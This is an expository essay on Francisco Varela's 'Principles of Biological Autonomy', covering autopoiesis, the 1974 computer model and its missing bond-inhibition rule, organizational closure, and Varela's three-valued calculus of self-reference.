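# Francisco Varela's "Principles of Biological Autonomy" (1979): closure, self-reference and the question of machine goals

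## The book and the theory of the living cell behind it

*Principles of Biological Autonomy* is a 1979 book by the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) about how living systems produce and maintain themselves. It begins by asking what makes a single cell one thing when its molecules keep coming and going. Varela then applies the answer to larger systems, chiefly the immune system and the nervous system. He uses "autonomy" in its literal sense of self-law, as the opposite of control, or law from outside.

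Varela was in his early thirties when the book came out. According to the Observer Web's *Francisco J. Varela*, an online archive, he received a Harvard doctorate in 1970 for work on the compound eyes of insects, taught at the University of Chile until 1973 and at the University of Colorado's medical school from 1974 to 1978, and then took a research position at New York University. The philosopher Evan Thompson met him in 1977 and later wrote a book with him. Thompson (2004) recalls in *Life and mind* that people in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) knew Varela at that time for a theory of the living cell he had developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana, and for a calculus of self-reference. The 1979 book combines the theory and the calculus.

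The book has sixteen chapters in three parts. Part I covers the cell, a computer model of it, development and evolution, and ends by generalizing from cells to a wider class of systems. Part II is about how to describe such systems. It covers what counts as an explanation of one and what mathematics suits a system that refers back to itself. In Part III Varela applies these ideas to the immune network and the nervous system, and closes with a chapter on knowledge, "Epistemology Naturalized". North-Holland published the original in New York. MIT Press published an annotated edition in 2025, in which Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo add an introductory essay to each part and more than 220 marginal notes, many of which link the text to later research.

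### The feedback picture

The preface is titled "Information and Control Revisited", after the ideas the book challenges. Cybernetics had given engineers and biologists a common way to describe a system as something that receives inputs, produces outputs, and corrects its errors by feedback, in which the effects of its output return as new input.

A thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, and when the thermostat measures 20 degrees, it switches the heater off. An engineer who knows the input, the output and the rule connecting them can predict what the device will do.

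The description is good, but it doesn't cover how the thermostat is made, set or repaired. A factory built the device, a person chose the 20 degrees, and if the casing cracks, the feedback loop does nothing to mend it. No factory builds a cell, and it has to replace its own parts for as long as it lives. Varela thought biologists who described cells only by inputs and outputs left this out.

### Organization, structure and the observer

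Varela and Maturana distinguished *organization* from *structure*, two words often used interchangeably, to describe how a cell stays the same while its material changes. The *organization* of a system is the set of relations among its components that make it the kind of system it is. Its *structure* is the actual components and relations that realize the organization at a given time. A thermostat with a metal strip and a thermostat with a chip differ in structure but share an organization. A living cell's structure changes from minute to minute, but it remains a cell only as long as it keeps its organization.

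The third term is the *observer*, the person who distinguishes a system from its background and describes it. "Anything said is said by an observer" is Maturana's best-known sentence, as Whitaker (1998) notes in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a dictionary of the theory that quotes the 1979 book at length. It reminds readers to distinguish what happens in a system from what somebody says about it. For instance, inputs exist only once an observer has decided where the system ends.

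The distinction between organization and structure is less clear than it looks. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, a doctoral thesis on computer models of the theory, von Kamp (2002) found it worrying that Maturana and Varela give organization so much importance but never specify which relations make up the organization of a living system. Bacteria and cells with a nucleus are both alive, but the definitions do not establish whether they share one organization and differ in structure or have two different organizations that both qualify as living.

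### Autopoiesis, with the cell as the example

Varela calls the organization of living things *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. His definition, which Whitaker quotes from page 13 of the book, describes a network of processes that produce components. These components must keep regenerating the network through their interactions, and they must make it a concrete unit in space with its own boundary. Varela calls any such system an autopoietic "machine", meaning only that its behavior follows from the properties and relations of its parts, with no vital force added.

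Chemical reactions in a cell produce many molecules, including those that make up its membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules together, and without it they would drift apart and the reactions would stop. If the reactions stopped, the membrane would decay because nothing would renew it.

This was an unusual definition of life. Randall Beer observes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific definitions list either the materials of living things or their typical activities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe had rejected both kinds of list in *Autopoiesis* (1974), the paper that introduced their computer model. They argued that reproduction in particular cannot belong to the definition, because a unit must exist before it can be reproduced. Evolution requires reproduction, so it comes later still.

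In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos argue against treating an autopoietic system as a thermostat that regulates a different variable. Readers have sometimes made this comparison, and Maturana encouraged it in 1975 when he described autopoietic systems as holding one critical variable constant, their own organization. The comparison draws on the framework of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose assumptions Bich and Arnellos consider different from those of autopoiesis and often incompatible with them. They hold that autopoiesis involves self-production and an intrinsic instability. A thermostat stays intact when it stops regulating, but a cell that stops producing itself soon falls apart.

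### Machines that make something else

Varela and Maturana called the contrasting class *allopoietic*, from the Greek for "other". An allopoietic machine produces something different from itself. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which makes cars but not factories. Builders put up the plant and mechanics repair it, while the assembly line does neither.

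Ribosomes, the molecular assemblies that build a cell's proteins, are a harder case because some of those proteins end up in new ribosomes. Varela, Maturana and Uribe class the ribosome as allopoietic rather than self-producing, because the processes that put a whole ribosome together are not the ones a ribosome carries out.

According to the passages that Whitaker quotes from page 15, the observer also sets the boundaries of an allopoietic machine by deciding what counts as its input and output, and therefore what it is for. One observer might include the loading dock in the car factory and another might not, whereas a cell's membrane exists whether or not an observer draws a boundary there.

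*The Minary Primitive* treats the two classes as mutually exclusive, but on page 16 of his book Varela allows an observer to describe the same system in both ways. A brewer can treat yeast as a device that turns sugar into alcohol, while the yeast cells go on producing themselves.

### The 1974 computer model

Varela, Maturana and Uribe built a minimal computer model of autopoiesis to show that nothing mysterious was involved. Varela gave the model a chapter in the 1979 book and printed the algorithm in Appendix A.

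The model is a flat grid. Most squares hold a particle of *substrate*, the raw material. One or a few hold a *catalyst*. Some are empty. Varela, Maturana and Uribe defined three reactions:

- Composition: a catalyst next to two substrate particles turns them into one *link*. The catalyst itself is unchanged, and a square falls empty.
- Concatenation: links that meet can bond into a chain. A link holds two bonds at most, so chains do not branch, and the rules forbid bends sharper than a right angle.
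- Disintegration: any link, bonded or free, may at any step fall apart into substrate.

At every time step, the program moves the particles at random, then runs production and decay. Free links and catalysts can push substrate aside, but bonded links stay where they are. Most importantly, substrate can pass through a chain of bonded links, while catalysts and free links cannot.

Eventually a chain may close into a ring with a catalyst inside. Substrate seeps in through the ring, and the catalyst turns it into new links, which cannot get out. When a link in the ring decays, a free link inside can drift into the gap and bond there, repairing the ring. The ring keeps the catalyst and free links in place, and they keep the ring repaired, which is the circular dependence of a cell with almost everything else removed.

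The 2024 paper *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* reruns the process with code based closely on Varela's algorithm. The first link appears at step 1. By step 8 the chain has nearly closed, but the rule about bends prevents the last bond. The awkwardly placed link happens to decay at step 16, which finally allows the remaining links to bond again and close the ring around the catalyst.

Decay also limits which rings can survive. A ring with any room inside needs about ten links, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that viable rings formed only when each link had less than roughly a 1 in 100 chance of decaying per step. At that rate, a ten-link ring would lose a link about every ten steps. A ring twice the size would lose links twice as often. Each repair would still require a free link to drift to the right spot, so large rings do not last.

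They add a remark that explains the theory better than the definition does. If the program stops while the ring is closed, every particle stays in place and the spatial pattern remains perfect. But the result is comparable to a crystal and is no longer autopoietic, because the unit existed only in the activity.

### What the published model left out

The published algorithm was incomplete for more than twenty years. In the 1990s the engineer Barry McMullin set out to reimplement the model, and in his first report on that work McMullin (1997) described significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the results published with it. Varela let him examine the original source code, which was written in FORTRAN IV and had never been published. It contained an interaction that was missing from every earlier description of the model, including the one in the 1979 appendix.

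McMullin and Varela (1997) named this rule chain-based bond inhibition. Two links may not bond if either has a neighbor that is already within a chain. Von Kamp explains that without the rule, the free links inside the ring tend to bond with one another. Bonded links cannot move, so when a gap opens, no free links are left to travel to it and the ring stays broken.

The self-repair took place in the original program, but the rules that its authors printed do not produce it. They listed the properties they considered indispensable (specific interactions, linkage, mobility and decay) but left out bond inhibition. McMullin and Varela therefore argued that researchers should publish a model's complete software along with its results.

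A second objection is that nothing in the model produces the catalyst. The 1974 paper ends with a six-point key for deciding whether something is autopoietic. The sixth point is whether the system produces all its components, except for permanent ones that are necessary for producing the others, and the catalyst qualifies under that exception. Von Kamp calls an exception here questionable and concludes that the rings in the original model are not autopoietic, although those in an extended version with autocatalysis and cell division are. The criticism has force, because a definition based on self-production should not need an exception for the component that produces the others.

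The model also contains no energy. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* points out that it leaves out physics and thermodynamics and deals only with abstract organization. Maturana and Varela would not have called the rings alive, since they reserved that word for autopoiesis in physical space. The 1974 paper suggests that liposomes, small bubbles of fatty molecules, might be a chemical counterpart if reactions inside one could make its membrane. Varela returned to the idea in 1989 in a paper with Luigi Luisi on self-replicating micelles, which are clusters of similar molecules. When McMullin (2004) reviewed the field in *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, it was still an open problem how the simple grid models relate to more detailed ones, and how either relates to work with real chemicals.

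### Why Varela wanted a wider concept

By 1979 Varela was worried that other people had begun to apply autopoiesis to things that are not cells, which he thought the definition did not allow. He gives two reasons on page 54 of the book, in a passage that Whitaker quotes. First, the relations that define autopoiesis are relations of production, in which components make components. Second, the clear cases, living cells and the grid model, all have a boundary in physical space or something like it.

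Animal societies and human institutions, which Varela mentions as further examples of autonomy, do not fit the definition of autopoiesis. A court of law keeps its identity as its judges change, largely through its own procedures. But those procedures do not produce the judges, and no membrane encloses the court. One could stretch "production" and "boundary" to cover such cases. Whitaker complains that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who adopted autopoiesis for the study of society, never said what the components and their organization were, so nobody could check whether the term applied.

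Varela kept the narrow definition of autopoiesis and looked for a more general property that cells would share with nervous systems and societies, which he called organizational closure. As in autopoiesis, the processes depend on one another in a circular way, but they don't have to produce their own components.

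## Organizational closure, and autonomy contrasted with control

The word "closure" comes from algebra. A set of numbers is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set always gives another member. The positive whole numbers are closed under addition, since adding any two gives another positive whole number, but not under subtraction, since 3 minus 5 is −2. Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, traces Varela's idea to this algebraic one. For Varela, a system has closure if the results of its operations stay within the system.

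In a cell or a nervous system, the operations are processes that go on in time. Whitaker quotes Varela's definition from page 55 of the 1979 book. A system is organizationally closed if its processes meet two conditions:

- Mutual dependence: the processes form a network and "recursively depend on each other" for their generation and realization. Each helps to bring about others that help to bring it about.
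- Unity: together they make the system a unit that an observer can recognize in the domain where the processes take place.

Neither condition requires a system to produce components or to have a boundary in physical space, the two criteria that had tied autopoiesis to cells. For the court of law, the domain could be legal acts, where one ruling leads to an appeal and the appeal leads to another ruling.

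Varela states the Closure Thesis on page 58: "Every autonomous system is organizationally closed." He defines an autonomous system as one whose own organization defines it as a unit. Cells are only one kind of autonomous system, so closure is necessary for life but not sufficient, as Mossio notes.

### Closed but not isolated

Varela and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen distinguished organizational closure from *interactional* closure, meaning total isolation, in a 1978 paper that Whitaker quotes. They assumed that every system interacts endlessly with its environment, since otherwise nobody could distinguish it. A cell sealed off from its surroundings would starve, but some critics still thought Varela was claiming that organisms are closed in this sense, which is what "closed system" meant in older systems theory.

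A cell constantly takes in sugar and gives off waste, but the circle of dependence among its processes persists. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, find the same point in a 1967 book by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who wrote that a living system's closure and its openness to exchange are "not on the same plane".

It is harder to say which interactions belong to the system and which are disturbances from outside. Varela and Goguen themselves called the line "admittedly fuzzy", because observers can distinguish systems by many criteria. For example, a physiologist who studies digestion might count gut bacteria as part of a person, while a geneticist who goes by human DNA would not. Varela and Goguen held that the boundary is perfectly clear once an observer fixes a criterion. This weakens but doesn't refute the idea that an autonomous system draws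 its own boundary, since the system's processes still determine what falls on each side after the observer chooses the criterion.

### Four test cases

A cell clearly meets the definition of organizational closure. Its enzymes speed up chemical reactions, some of which build enzymes while others supply the energy to do so. The membrane makes the cell a recognizable unit.

A thermostat has a loop too, but its processes do not depend on one another in the same way. If someone disconnects the heater, the thermometer keeps measuring. The loop affects what the thermometer reads, but not whether it measures. It is also doubtful that the loop forms a unity, since it runs through the air of the room, and only an observer interested in temperature would count the air, the heater and the device on the wall as one thing.

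A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, the heat vaporizes it, and the vapor burns and gives off more heat. The hot gas rises and pulls in the fresh air that keeps the vapor burning. Each process depends on the others, and the flame has a visible edge. It seems to meet both conditions, although hardly anyone would call it autonomous.

Varela widened the concept partly to cover the nervous system. Nerve cells act on other nerve cells, and some act on muscles, which move the body and so change what reaches the senses. When a person turns her head, for example, she changes the activity of her own retinas. Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, had described this circle in 1948 and treated it as feedback. Maturana went further and, according to Rubin and colleagues, concluded from experiments on vision that the activity of nerve cells must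 form a closed system. His later book with Varela, which Whitaker quotes, describes the nervous system as a closed network in which every change of activity "leads to further changes" of activity.

The nervous system is not autopoietic, because cell chemistry and the blood supply, rather than nerve activity, produce nerve cells. It can still be organizationally closed, because the relevant processes are changes in nerve activity, and these changes produce one another.

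But the changes in a thermostat also lead to one another, since heating leads to switching off and cooling leads to switching on. If it is enough for one change to trigger the next, the thermostat is closed. If the processes must also sustain one another's existence, the thermostat is not closed, but the nervous system may not be either. Nerve activity does sustain nerve cells indirectly, by keeping the animal breathing and fed, but the closed system is then the whole animal. It is difficult to see how the definition on page 55 can both exclude the thermostat and clearly include the nervous system.

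### Inputs and perturbations

Varela contrasted two ways of describing what the world does to a system. Suppose a doctor shines a light into a patient's eye and the pupil narrows. In a control description, the light is an input and the pupil's width is an output, linked by the rule that more light means a smaller pupil. This description is all the doctor needs to check the reflex.

In an autonomous description, the same light is a *perturbation*. It triggers a change in the nervous system, but the system's ongoing activity determines what that change is. Fear widens the pupils, so the same light can leave a frightened patient with wider pupils than a calm one. When the pupils narrow, less light reaches the retina, so part of what the doctor called the input is a result of the system's own activity.

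An engineer could fairly answer that a good input-output model includes internal states, and that fear can be one of them. Varela lists "state transitions" among the terms of control. But an observer uses a control description to predict the output, and an autonomous description to learn which changes the system can undergo and still be the same system. Maturana and Varela call such changes *compensations*, by which they do not mean a return to the earlier state. A thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, whereas a child who has burned her hand on a stove never goes back to her previous state, but the network that has learned to avoid the stove is still closed.

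The environment still matters on this view. According to Whitaker, Varela writes on page 32 that a living system's organization determines which changes it can undergo without losing its identity, while the sequence of disturbances determines the sequence of those changes. For example, two genetically identical plants can grow into different shapes if one is on a windy hill and the other is in a sheltered garden. The wind affects which of the possible shapes comes about, though it doesn't specify either shape.

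Varela and Goguen distinguish two views of a system. The "behavioral" view deals with two levels, the system and its environment, and the "recursive" view adds the system's parts as a third. An observer who takes the recursive view treats outside influences on the whole system as perturbations, but still describes each part by its inputs and outputs. For example, a neuroscientist may regard the brain as a closed network and still describe a single neuron as a cell that receives signals and fires.

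### The two vocabularies, and why Varela kept both

Varela listed the terms of the two approaches in Table 13.1 (p. 206). The row for autonomy contains identity, connectivity, indefinite recursion, stability, resilience, ontogenesis (the history of an individual's changes), and the pair "perturbations - compensations". It also contains eigenbehavior, a pattern that an operation leaves unchanged, and cognitive domain, the range of interactions a system can enter without losing its identity. The row for control contains coordination of parts, hierarchical levels, finite recursion, signal flow, state transitions, input-output, and the black box, a device that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs.

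The control row also lists dissipative structures, which are patterns, such as whirlpools and candle flames, that last only while energy flows through them. Varela evidently did not consider them good examples of autonomy, although the definition on page 55 gives him no obvious way to exclude them.

Varela did not want biologists to give up the vocabulary of control. The brewer's and the biologist's descriptions of yeast are complementary in his sense (p. 16), and the choice between them depends on what the observer needs.

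Varela uses the genetic code as an example of a useful shorthand. Biologists say that a triplet of bases in DNA "codes for" an amino acid, as if the cell were reading a message. Varela allows this (pp. 79–80) because the triplet abbreviates a long chain of chemical steps that take place regularly inside the cell, and biologists can spell that chain out. He accepts talk of symbols only if it stands for a regular chain of events within the system's own closure.

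Varela does not fully reconcile two of his claims about autonomy. He calls the duality of autonomy and control "universal", which suggests that any system can be described either way. Yet on page 15 he says that allopoietic machines, such as the car factory, are not autonomous. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these claims is to say that any system can be described in terms of control, but a description in terms of autonomy is accurate only where there is a closed network. The two descriptions would then be complementary for cells but not for car factories.

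### Is the thesis true by definition?

Varela introduces closure on page 55 with the words "We shall say that autonomous systems are organizationally closed," which is how one words a definition. Three pages later he presents the same statement as a thesis. If the thesis only restates the definition, no observation could count against it.

Varela and Goguen traced the thesis to the decade before 1978, when, they wrote, people who described whole systems, especially living ones, kept finding circular networks rather than "a tree of hierarchical processes". They then proposed using closure, which had been an observed feature of wholes, as the criterion for what a whole is.

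They openly called the thesis "a methodological guideline". The researcher should assume that a system is closed, trace its pathways one by one until the network is complete, then put all the circuits together and see what kinds of stability they can generate. Someone studying blood sugar who found that insulin lowers it would go on to ask what raises it again, what affects the release of insulin, and whether these effects together keep the level within a range. At one stage of this work, the researcher fixes certain interactions for a purpose and describes the system's inputs and outputs.

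The thesis is sensible as a guideline, and scientists can judge it by whether it leads them to connections they would have missed. But a guideline cannot also serve as evidence that a particular system is autonomous. The thesis also needs a narrower scope than Varela and Goguen gave it in 1978, when they wrote "Every system-whole is organizationally closed". A brick is a distinguishable whole with very stable properties, but it has no network of processes that sustain one another. The statement is therefore false unless "system" already excludes bricks, in which case its truth again depends on the definition.

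### Does the definition admit too much?

The candle flame suggests that it does. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) raises a similar objection to the narrower concept, autopoiesis. It argues that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces a substance that speeds up the same reaction, already has the defining features of autopoiesis, although it is not alive and has no purposes. If so, Varela's wider concept also includes autocatalysis.

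Other theorists have proposed stricter kinds of closure. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen began with the difference between what a thing is made from and what makes it. When an enzyme turns food into some product, the food is the *material* cause and the enzyme is the *efficient* cause. Enzymes wear out, so something must make new ones, and something must make whatever does that, and so on without end. Rosen avoided the regress with three mappings that form a loop, which Mossio sets out:

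- Metabolism, f: A → B. The enzymes f turn food A into products B.
- Repair, Φ: B → f. A repair process Φ turns products into new enzymes.
- Replication, B: f → Φ. The products, acting on the enzymes, renew the repair process.

The symbol before each colon is a maker. The three makers, f, Φ and B, also appear after arrows, as things made. The food, A, never appears after an arrow because it comes from outside the system. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation, and in 1991 he argued that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. Replication is the hardest of the three processes to match with anything in a real cell, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can physically isolate it.

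A flame fails Rosen's test. The wick helps to make the flame, and the flame does not make wicks.

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio proposed *closure of constraints* in 2015. A constraint acts on a process while remaining roughly unchanged for the duration of that process. For example, the wall of an artery directs the blood without being used up by it. Over months the wall needs repair, which depends on other constraints in the body, and some of those depend on the artery. Constraints are closed when they maintain one another in this way.

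This idea owes something to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had linked constraints to energy. Exploding gas pushes in every direction and does useful work in an engine only because a cylinder channels it. Unlike the engine, a cell uses its work to rebuild at least some of the structures that make the work possible. A flame again does not qualify, since it neither rebuilds its wick nor replaces its wax. Even so, philosophers have objected that closure of constraints applies to many simple things that are not alive.

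Rubin and colleagues compare these and other theories by asking what is closed in each. For Ashby it was information, for Maturana operations, for Rosen efficient causes, for Montévil and Mossio constraints, and for Kauffman, in his work on the origin of life, catalysts. They regard the theories as different approaches to one phenomenon, and argue that the most coherent account, close to Rosen's, is a circle of efficient causes. This account distinguishes closure from feedback alone and from self-organizing patterns that last only while something outside supplies them.

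The stricter notion, however, excludes cases for which Varela wanted a wider concept. Nerve cells direct nerve activity, but the activity does not make nerve cells, so the nervous system taken by itself is not closed to efficient causation, and neither is a court. Rubin and colleagues also report that Zaretzky and Letelier showed in 2002 that Rosen's systems and autopoietic ones are equivalent. That would make Rosen's closure more a rival to autopoiesis, which Varela had deliberately kept for cells, than a repaired version of his general concept. It is hard to see how a single notion could exclude flames by requiring production and still include nervous systems and societies, which do not produce their own parts in the required sense.

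### Control without fixed inputs and outputs

Control theory has also changed since 1979. Raginsky (2023), in *Biological Autonomy*, observes that followers of Maturana and Varela define their view against a cybernetics of inputs, outputs, feedback and internal representations. He argues that the control theorist Jan Willems's "behavioral approach", which doesn't require designating inputs and outputs in advance, is a better background for understanding autonomy. Confusingly, Varela and Goguen used "behavioral" for the input-output view that Willems wanted to get away from.

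Willems described a system by the set of all the ways its variables can change together over time. In an electrical resistor, voltage equals current times resistance. This equation rules out some combinations of voltage and current, but it does not make either the cause of the other. Connected systems share variables, which can then change only in ways that both systems allow. In this theory, controlling a system means connecting it to another that rules out the unwanted changes. For example, a spring and damper make a door close gently without a sensor, signal or command.

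This is a strong objection to the contrast between inputs and perturbations. If control theorists can do without fixed inputs, a biologist can avoid them without leaving control theory. Varela could not have been expected to foresee this, since the papers by Willems that Raginsky cites date from 1989 onward, but anyone who repeats the contrast today should take it into account. The two sides also partly agree, since Varela and Goguen had said that a researcher fixes inputs and outputs with a purpose in mind, and Willems likewise left the choice to the modeler.

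The objection is weaker against closure itself. The equations for the door describe how the spring, the damper and the door move together, given that all three exist. Varela wanted to know how a system maintains the processes that such equations describe. A model in Willems's style could include the production and decay of parts among its variables, but the modeler would still need some definition of closure to say which patterns of production make the system a self-maintaining whole.

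## The logic and mathematics of self-reference

In a recollection quoted by Whitaker, Maturana says that around 1972 Varela told him that if a circular organization is enough to characterize living systems, "one should be able to put it in more formal terms." Maturana agreed but thought a complete description in words had to come first. They wrote that description together, and Varela then looked for the mathematics. Self-reference was so central to this work that one working title for the 1979 book was *Whole Systems: The Cybernetics and Epistemology of Self-Reference*. Rubin and colleagues found this title in a 1978 book by Rosen.

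In an organizationally closed network, each process depends on others that depend on it, so a full description of one process eventually leads back to it. Circular descriptions can be harmless, as in "This sentence has five words", which is true. But "This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false. A critic could suspect that a theory of self-producing systems has a similar fault. Ranulph Glanville, a cyberneticist who worked with Varela, writes in *Francisco Varela a working memory* (2024) that he believed Varela developed his calculus to deal with this problem and give the theory a mathematical basis.

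### Spencer-Brown's two rules

Varela started from the *calculus of indications*, which the English mathematician George Spencer-Brown published in *Laws of Form* (1969). According to Robertson's *Some-thing from No-thing*, Spencer-Brown left academic logic in the 1950s for a firm that designed electronic switching networks, including some for the British railways. A complicated network amounts to a long series of choices between two branches, and he found the existing algebra of logic too clumsy for such networks.

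His notation has a single symbol, the mark, which separates an inside from an outside. A pair of brackets can do the same job. An empty pair, stands for the marked state, and blank space stands for the unmarked state. There are two rules:

- Calling:( ) =. Repeating a name adds nothing to it.
- Crossing: (( )) = blank. Someone who crosses a border and then crosses it again is back where she started.

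These rules reduce any finite arrangement of brackets to one of the two states. In ((( ))( )), for example, the double pair on the left vanishes by the rule of crossing. This leaves (( )), which vanishes by the same rule, so the whole expression is unmarked.

One can use the calculus as a logic by reading the marked state as "true", the unmarked state as "false", (p) as "not p", and pq as "p or q", where p and q are any expressions.

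### An equation with no solution

Spencer-Brown also considered expressions that appear inside themselves, which he called *re-entry*. An example is the equation f = ((f)). The two extra pairs of brackets cancel, so the equation holds whether f is marked or blank and does not determine which.

With one pair of brackets fewer, f = (f), neither value works:

- Suppose f is marked. Then (f) is (( )), which is blank, so f is blank.
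- Suppose f is blank. Then (f) is, which is marked, so f is marked.

Admitting such an f also ruins the rest of the calculus. In two-valued logic "p or not p" is always true, so p(p) is always marked. Putting f for p makes f(f) marked. Since (f) equals f, f(f) is the same as ff, which reduces to f because repetition adds nothing. So f is marked. But then (f) is unmarked, and since (f) equals f, f is unmarked too. The marked and unmarked states are now equal, and the calculus can no longer distinguish anything.

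Spencer-Brown compared this with the history of imaginary numbers. No ordinary number gives −1 when multiplied by itself, but mathematicians found it useful to add one that does and call it i. The equation x² = −1 can also be written x = −1/x, with x on both sides, much like f = (f). Robertson says that Spencer-Brown used these impossible expressions in his engineering work, without telling his superiors, before he realized that they resembled imaginary numbers.

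### The autonomous value

Varela's *A Calculus for Self-Reference* (1975) added a third state to the calculus, the *autonomous value*, which he described as arising "autonomously by self-indication". If □ stands for this value, its basic property is (□) = □, which means it equals its own negation. The equation f = (f) then has a solution, f = □.

Varela (1979), in *The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic*, turned the three states into truth values. His table for "not" is:

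| p | not p |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| autonomous | autonomous |

The table for "p or q", with p down the side and q along the top, is:

| | true | false | autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **false** | true | false | autonomous |
| **autonomous** | true | autonomous | autonomous |

An "or" statement is true if one of its parts is true, whatever the other part is. If neither part is true and at least one is autonomous, the whole is autonomous.

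Let p be "This sentence is false", which is autonomous. By the first table, "not p" is autonomous too, so by the bottom right corner of the second table, "p or not p" is also autonomous. This is a large departure from ordinary logic, where "p or not p" is true for every p, but it saves the calculus, because the argument that made the marked and unmarked states equal began with f(f) =, and that step is no longer allowed.

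Robertson correctly points out that Varela accepts self-reference as basic and does not resolve the paradox. But mathematicians showed that one could calculate safely with the square root of −1 without explaining it away, and Varela set out to show the same for □.

### Kleene's logic and Varela's additions

Varela notes that the tables are identical to the ones the logician Stephen Kleene described in 1938, with "undefined" as the third value. Kleene's reading makes the table for "or" easy to understand. A computer that has found one part to be true can return "true" for the whole, even if its calculation of the other part never finishes.

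Varela claimed a different way of drawing conclusions as his own contribution. Logicians usually work with implication: from p and "p implies q", they infer q. Varela instead allowed only the replacement of one expression by another that always has the same value. He avoided implication because of how it behaves when there is a third value, "autonomous". "p implies q" means "not p or q", so if p is autonomous, even "p implies p" is autonomous instead of true. To keep such formulas as theorems, Kleene's system has to accept formulas whose value is sometimes "undefined", so someone who knows only that a formula is a theorem cannot tell whether it is true or undefined. By contrast, the equation p = p holds whatever the value of p.

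Varela could still recover Kleene's theorems, as the expressions that satisfy p = □p. If p is true or autonomous, □p has the same value. But if p is false, □p is autonomous and the equation fails. The equation therefore holds for exactly the formulas that are never false, and other equations can separate true formulas from autonomous ones.

He also reported that the system is consistent and complete. It is consistent because once every letter in an expression has a value, the whole expression has exactly one value. It is complete because, whenever two expressions always agree, his three axioms are enough to prove them equal. Adding any equation that the axioms do not already yield causes a contradiction. For example, if the old law p(p) = mark is restored, putting □ for p gives □ = mark. Negating both sides gives □ = blank, so the marked and unmarked states are equal again. Varela contrasted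 this system with an earlier calculus by F. G. Asenjo, which used tables of the same type but whose axioms he considered incomplete.

The paper ends with a defect that Varela found. He introduced a way of writing "the value of p is v", so that a statement could be about the value of a statement. "The value of this statement is false" turned out to be autonomous, as he wanted. The defect appears when p is this paradoxical statement and q is the statement "p is autonomous". Since q does not refer to itself and what it asserts is correct, it ought to be true, but the table makes it autonomous.

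Varela called this result "highly unpalatable" and blamed the use of truth tables, which record only the values of statements, not what they are about. The defect is awkward for a theory that distinguishes carefully between a system and an observer's description of it. The three-valued logic would treat a biologist's statement that a cell refers to itself as if the statement referred to itself. Varela suggested that working directly with re-entering expressions might avoid the problem.

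### Re-entry as an oscillation

The equation f = (f) is contradictory only if both sides describe the same moment. In the 1979 book Varela also developed a reading in which applying the brackets takes time, so that the next value of f is the negation of the present one, and f alternates between marked and unmarked at each step. An old electric doorbell works like this. The current powers a magnet, the magnet pulls the hammer, and the hammer's movement breaks the circuit. The magnet then releases the hammer, which springs back and closes the circuit again.

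Spencer-Brown had suggested this reading, and Varela described it as "one of his most outstanding contributions" (p. 138). Varela worked out the mathematics with Louis Kauffman, a mathematician in Chicago. According to Robertson, their joint paper "Form Dynamics" is the core of chapter 12's discussion of waveforms.

The same equation also has a solution that does not involve time. Kauffman's *Laws of Form* (2024), a paper named after Spencer-Brown's book, describes an infinite nest of marks, ((((…)))). Adding another outer pair of brackets leaves the nest unchanged, so it satisfies f = (f). A finite nest is marked if it has an odd number of pairs and unmarked if it has an even number, so building one up a pair at a time produces the doorbell's alternation.

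Reading f as an oscillation preserves information that the autonomous value loses. If two lamps blink in turn, so that one is always on while the other is off, "at least one lamp is on" is true at every moment. In Varela's table, however, "autonomous or autonomous" is only autonomous, because a single third value cannot record whether two oscillations are in step. In *EigenForm*, Kauffman gives the two oscillations separate values, i and j, with the rule that "i or j" is true. This gives a four-valued logic, for which he reports a completeness theorem.

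Self-reference can even be handled without extra values. Kauffman and James Flagg proposed that anyone who replaces f with (f) must replace every f in the expression at once. The earlier contradiction depended on changing f(f) into ff, which replaces (f) but leaves the other f unchanged. Under Flagg's rule, f(f) becomes (f)((f)), which equals (f)f and is still marked, so no contradiction follows and two values are enough. The autonomous value is therefore one good way to make self-reference safe, but avoiding paradox does not require it.

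### Eigenbehavior

Repeating an operation does not always produce an oscillation. With x = −1/x, starting from 1 gives −1, then 1, then −1, without end. With x = 1 + 1/x, starting from 1 gives:

2, 1.5, 1.667, 1.6, 1.625, 1.615, 1.619, 1.618, …

The results settle near 1.618, the golden ratio. Putting that number into 1 + 1/x gives the same number back, so mathematicians call it a *fixed point* of the operation. Heinz von Foerster, the cyberneticist whose laboratory in Illinois both Maturana and Varela visited, called this kind of stability *eigenbehavior* ("eigen" is German for "own") and applied the term to perception. In Kauffman's notation in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, an observer O perceives a stable object A when O(A) = A, meaning that the observer's activity leaves the object's form unchanged.

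Eigenbehavior suited Varela's picture of a closed system, in which each state arises from the system's own previous state. It also gives a simple model of a perturbation, where something outside changes the state but the system's own operation determines what follows. Suppose the sequence has reached 1.618 and somebody changes the number to 3. The next results are 1.333, 1.75, 1.571 and 1.636, and the sequence is soon back near 1.618.

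But a fixed point need not be stable. The operation 1 + 1/x has a second one, near −0.618. Starting from −0.62, the results move away from it (−0.613, −0.632, −0.583) and eventually settle at 1.618. To explain why a cell persists, a biologist would have to show that its pattern recovers from disturbances, and the equation O(A) = A does not establish that.

### Does autonomy have to be assumed?

Varela added the autonomous value to his calculus as a basic element. In *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, Kauffman argues that this was unnecessary because one can construct autonomous states. His construction uses a *reflexive domain*, a collection in which every member is also an operation that can act on any member, including itself. Any operation defined using the members is also a member.

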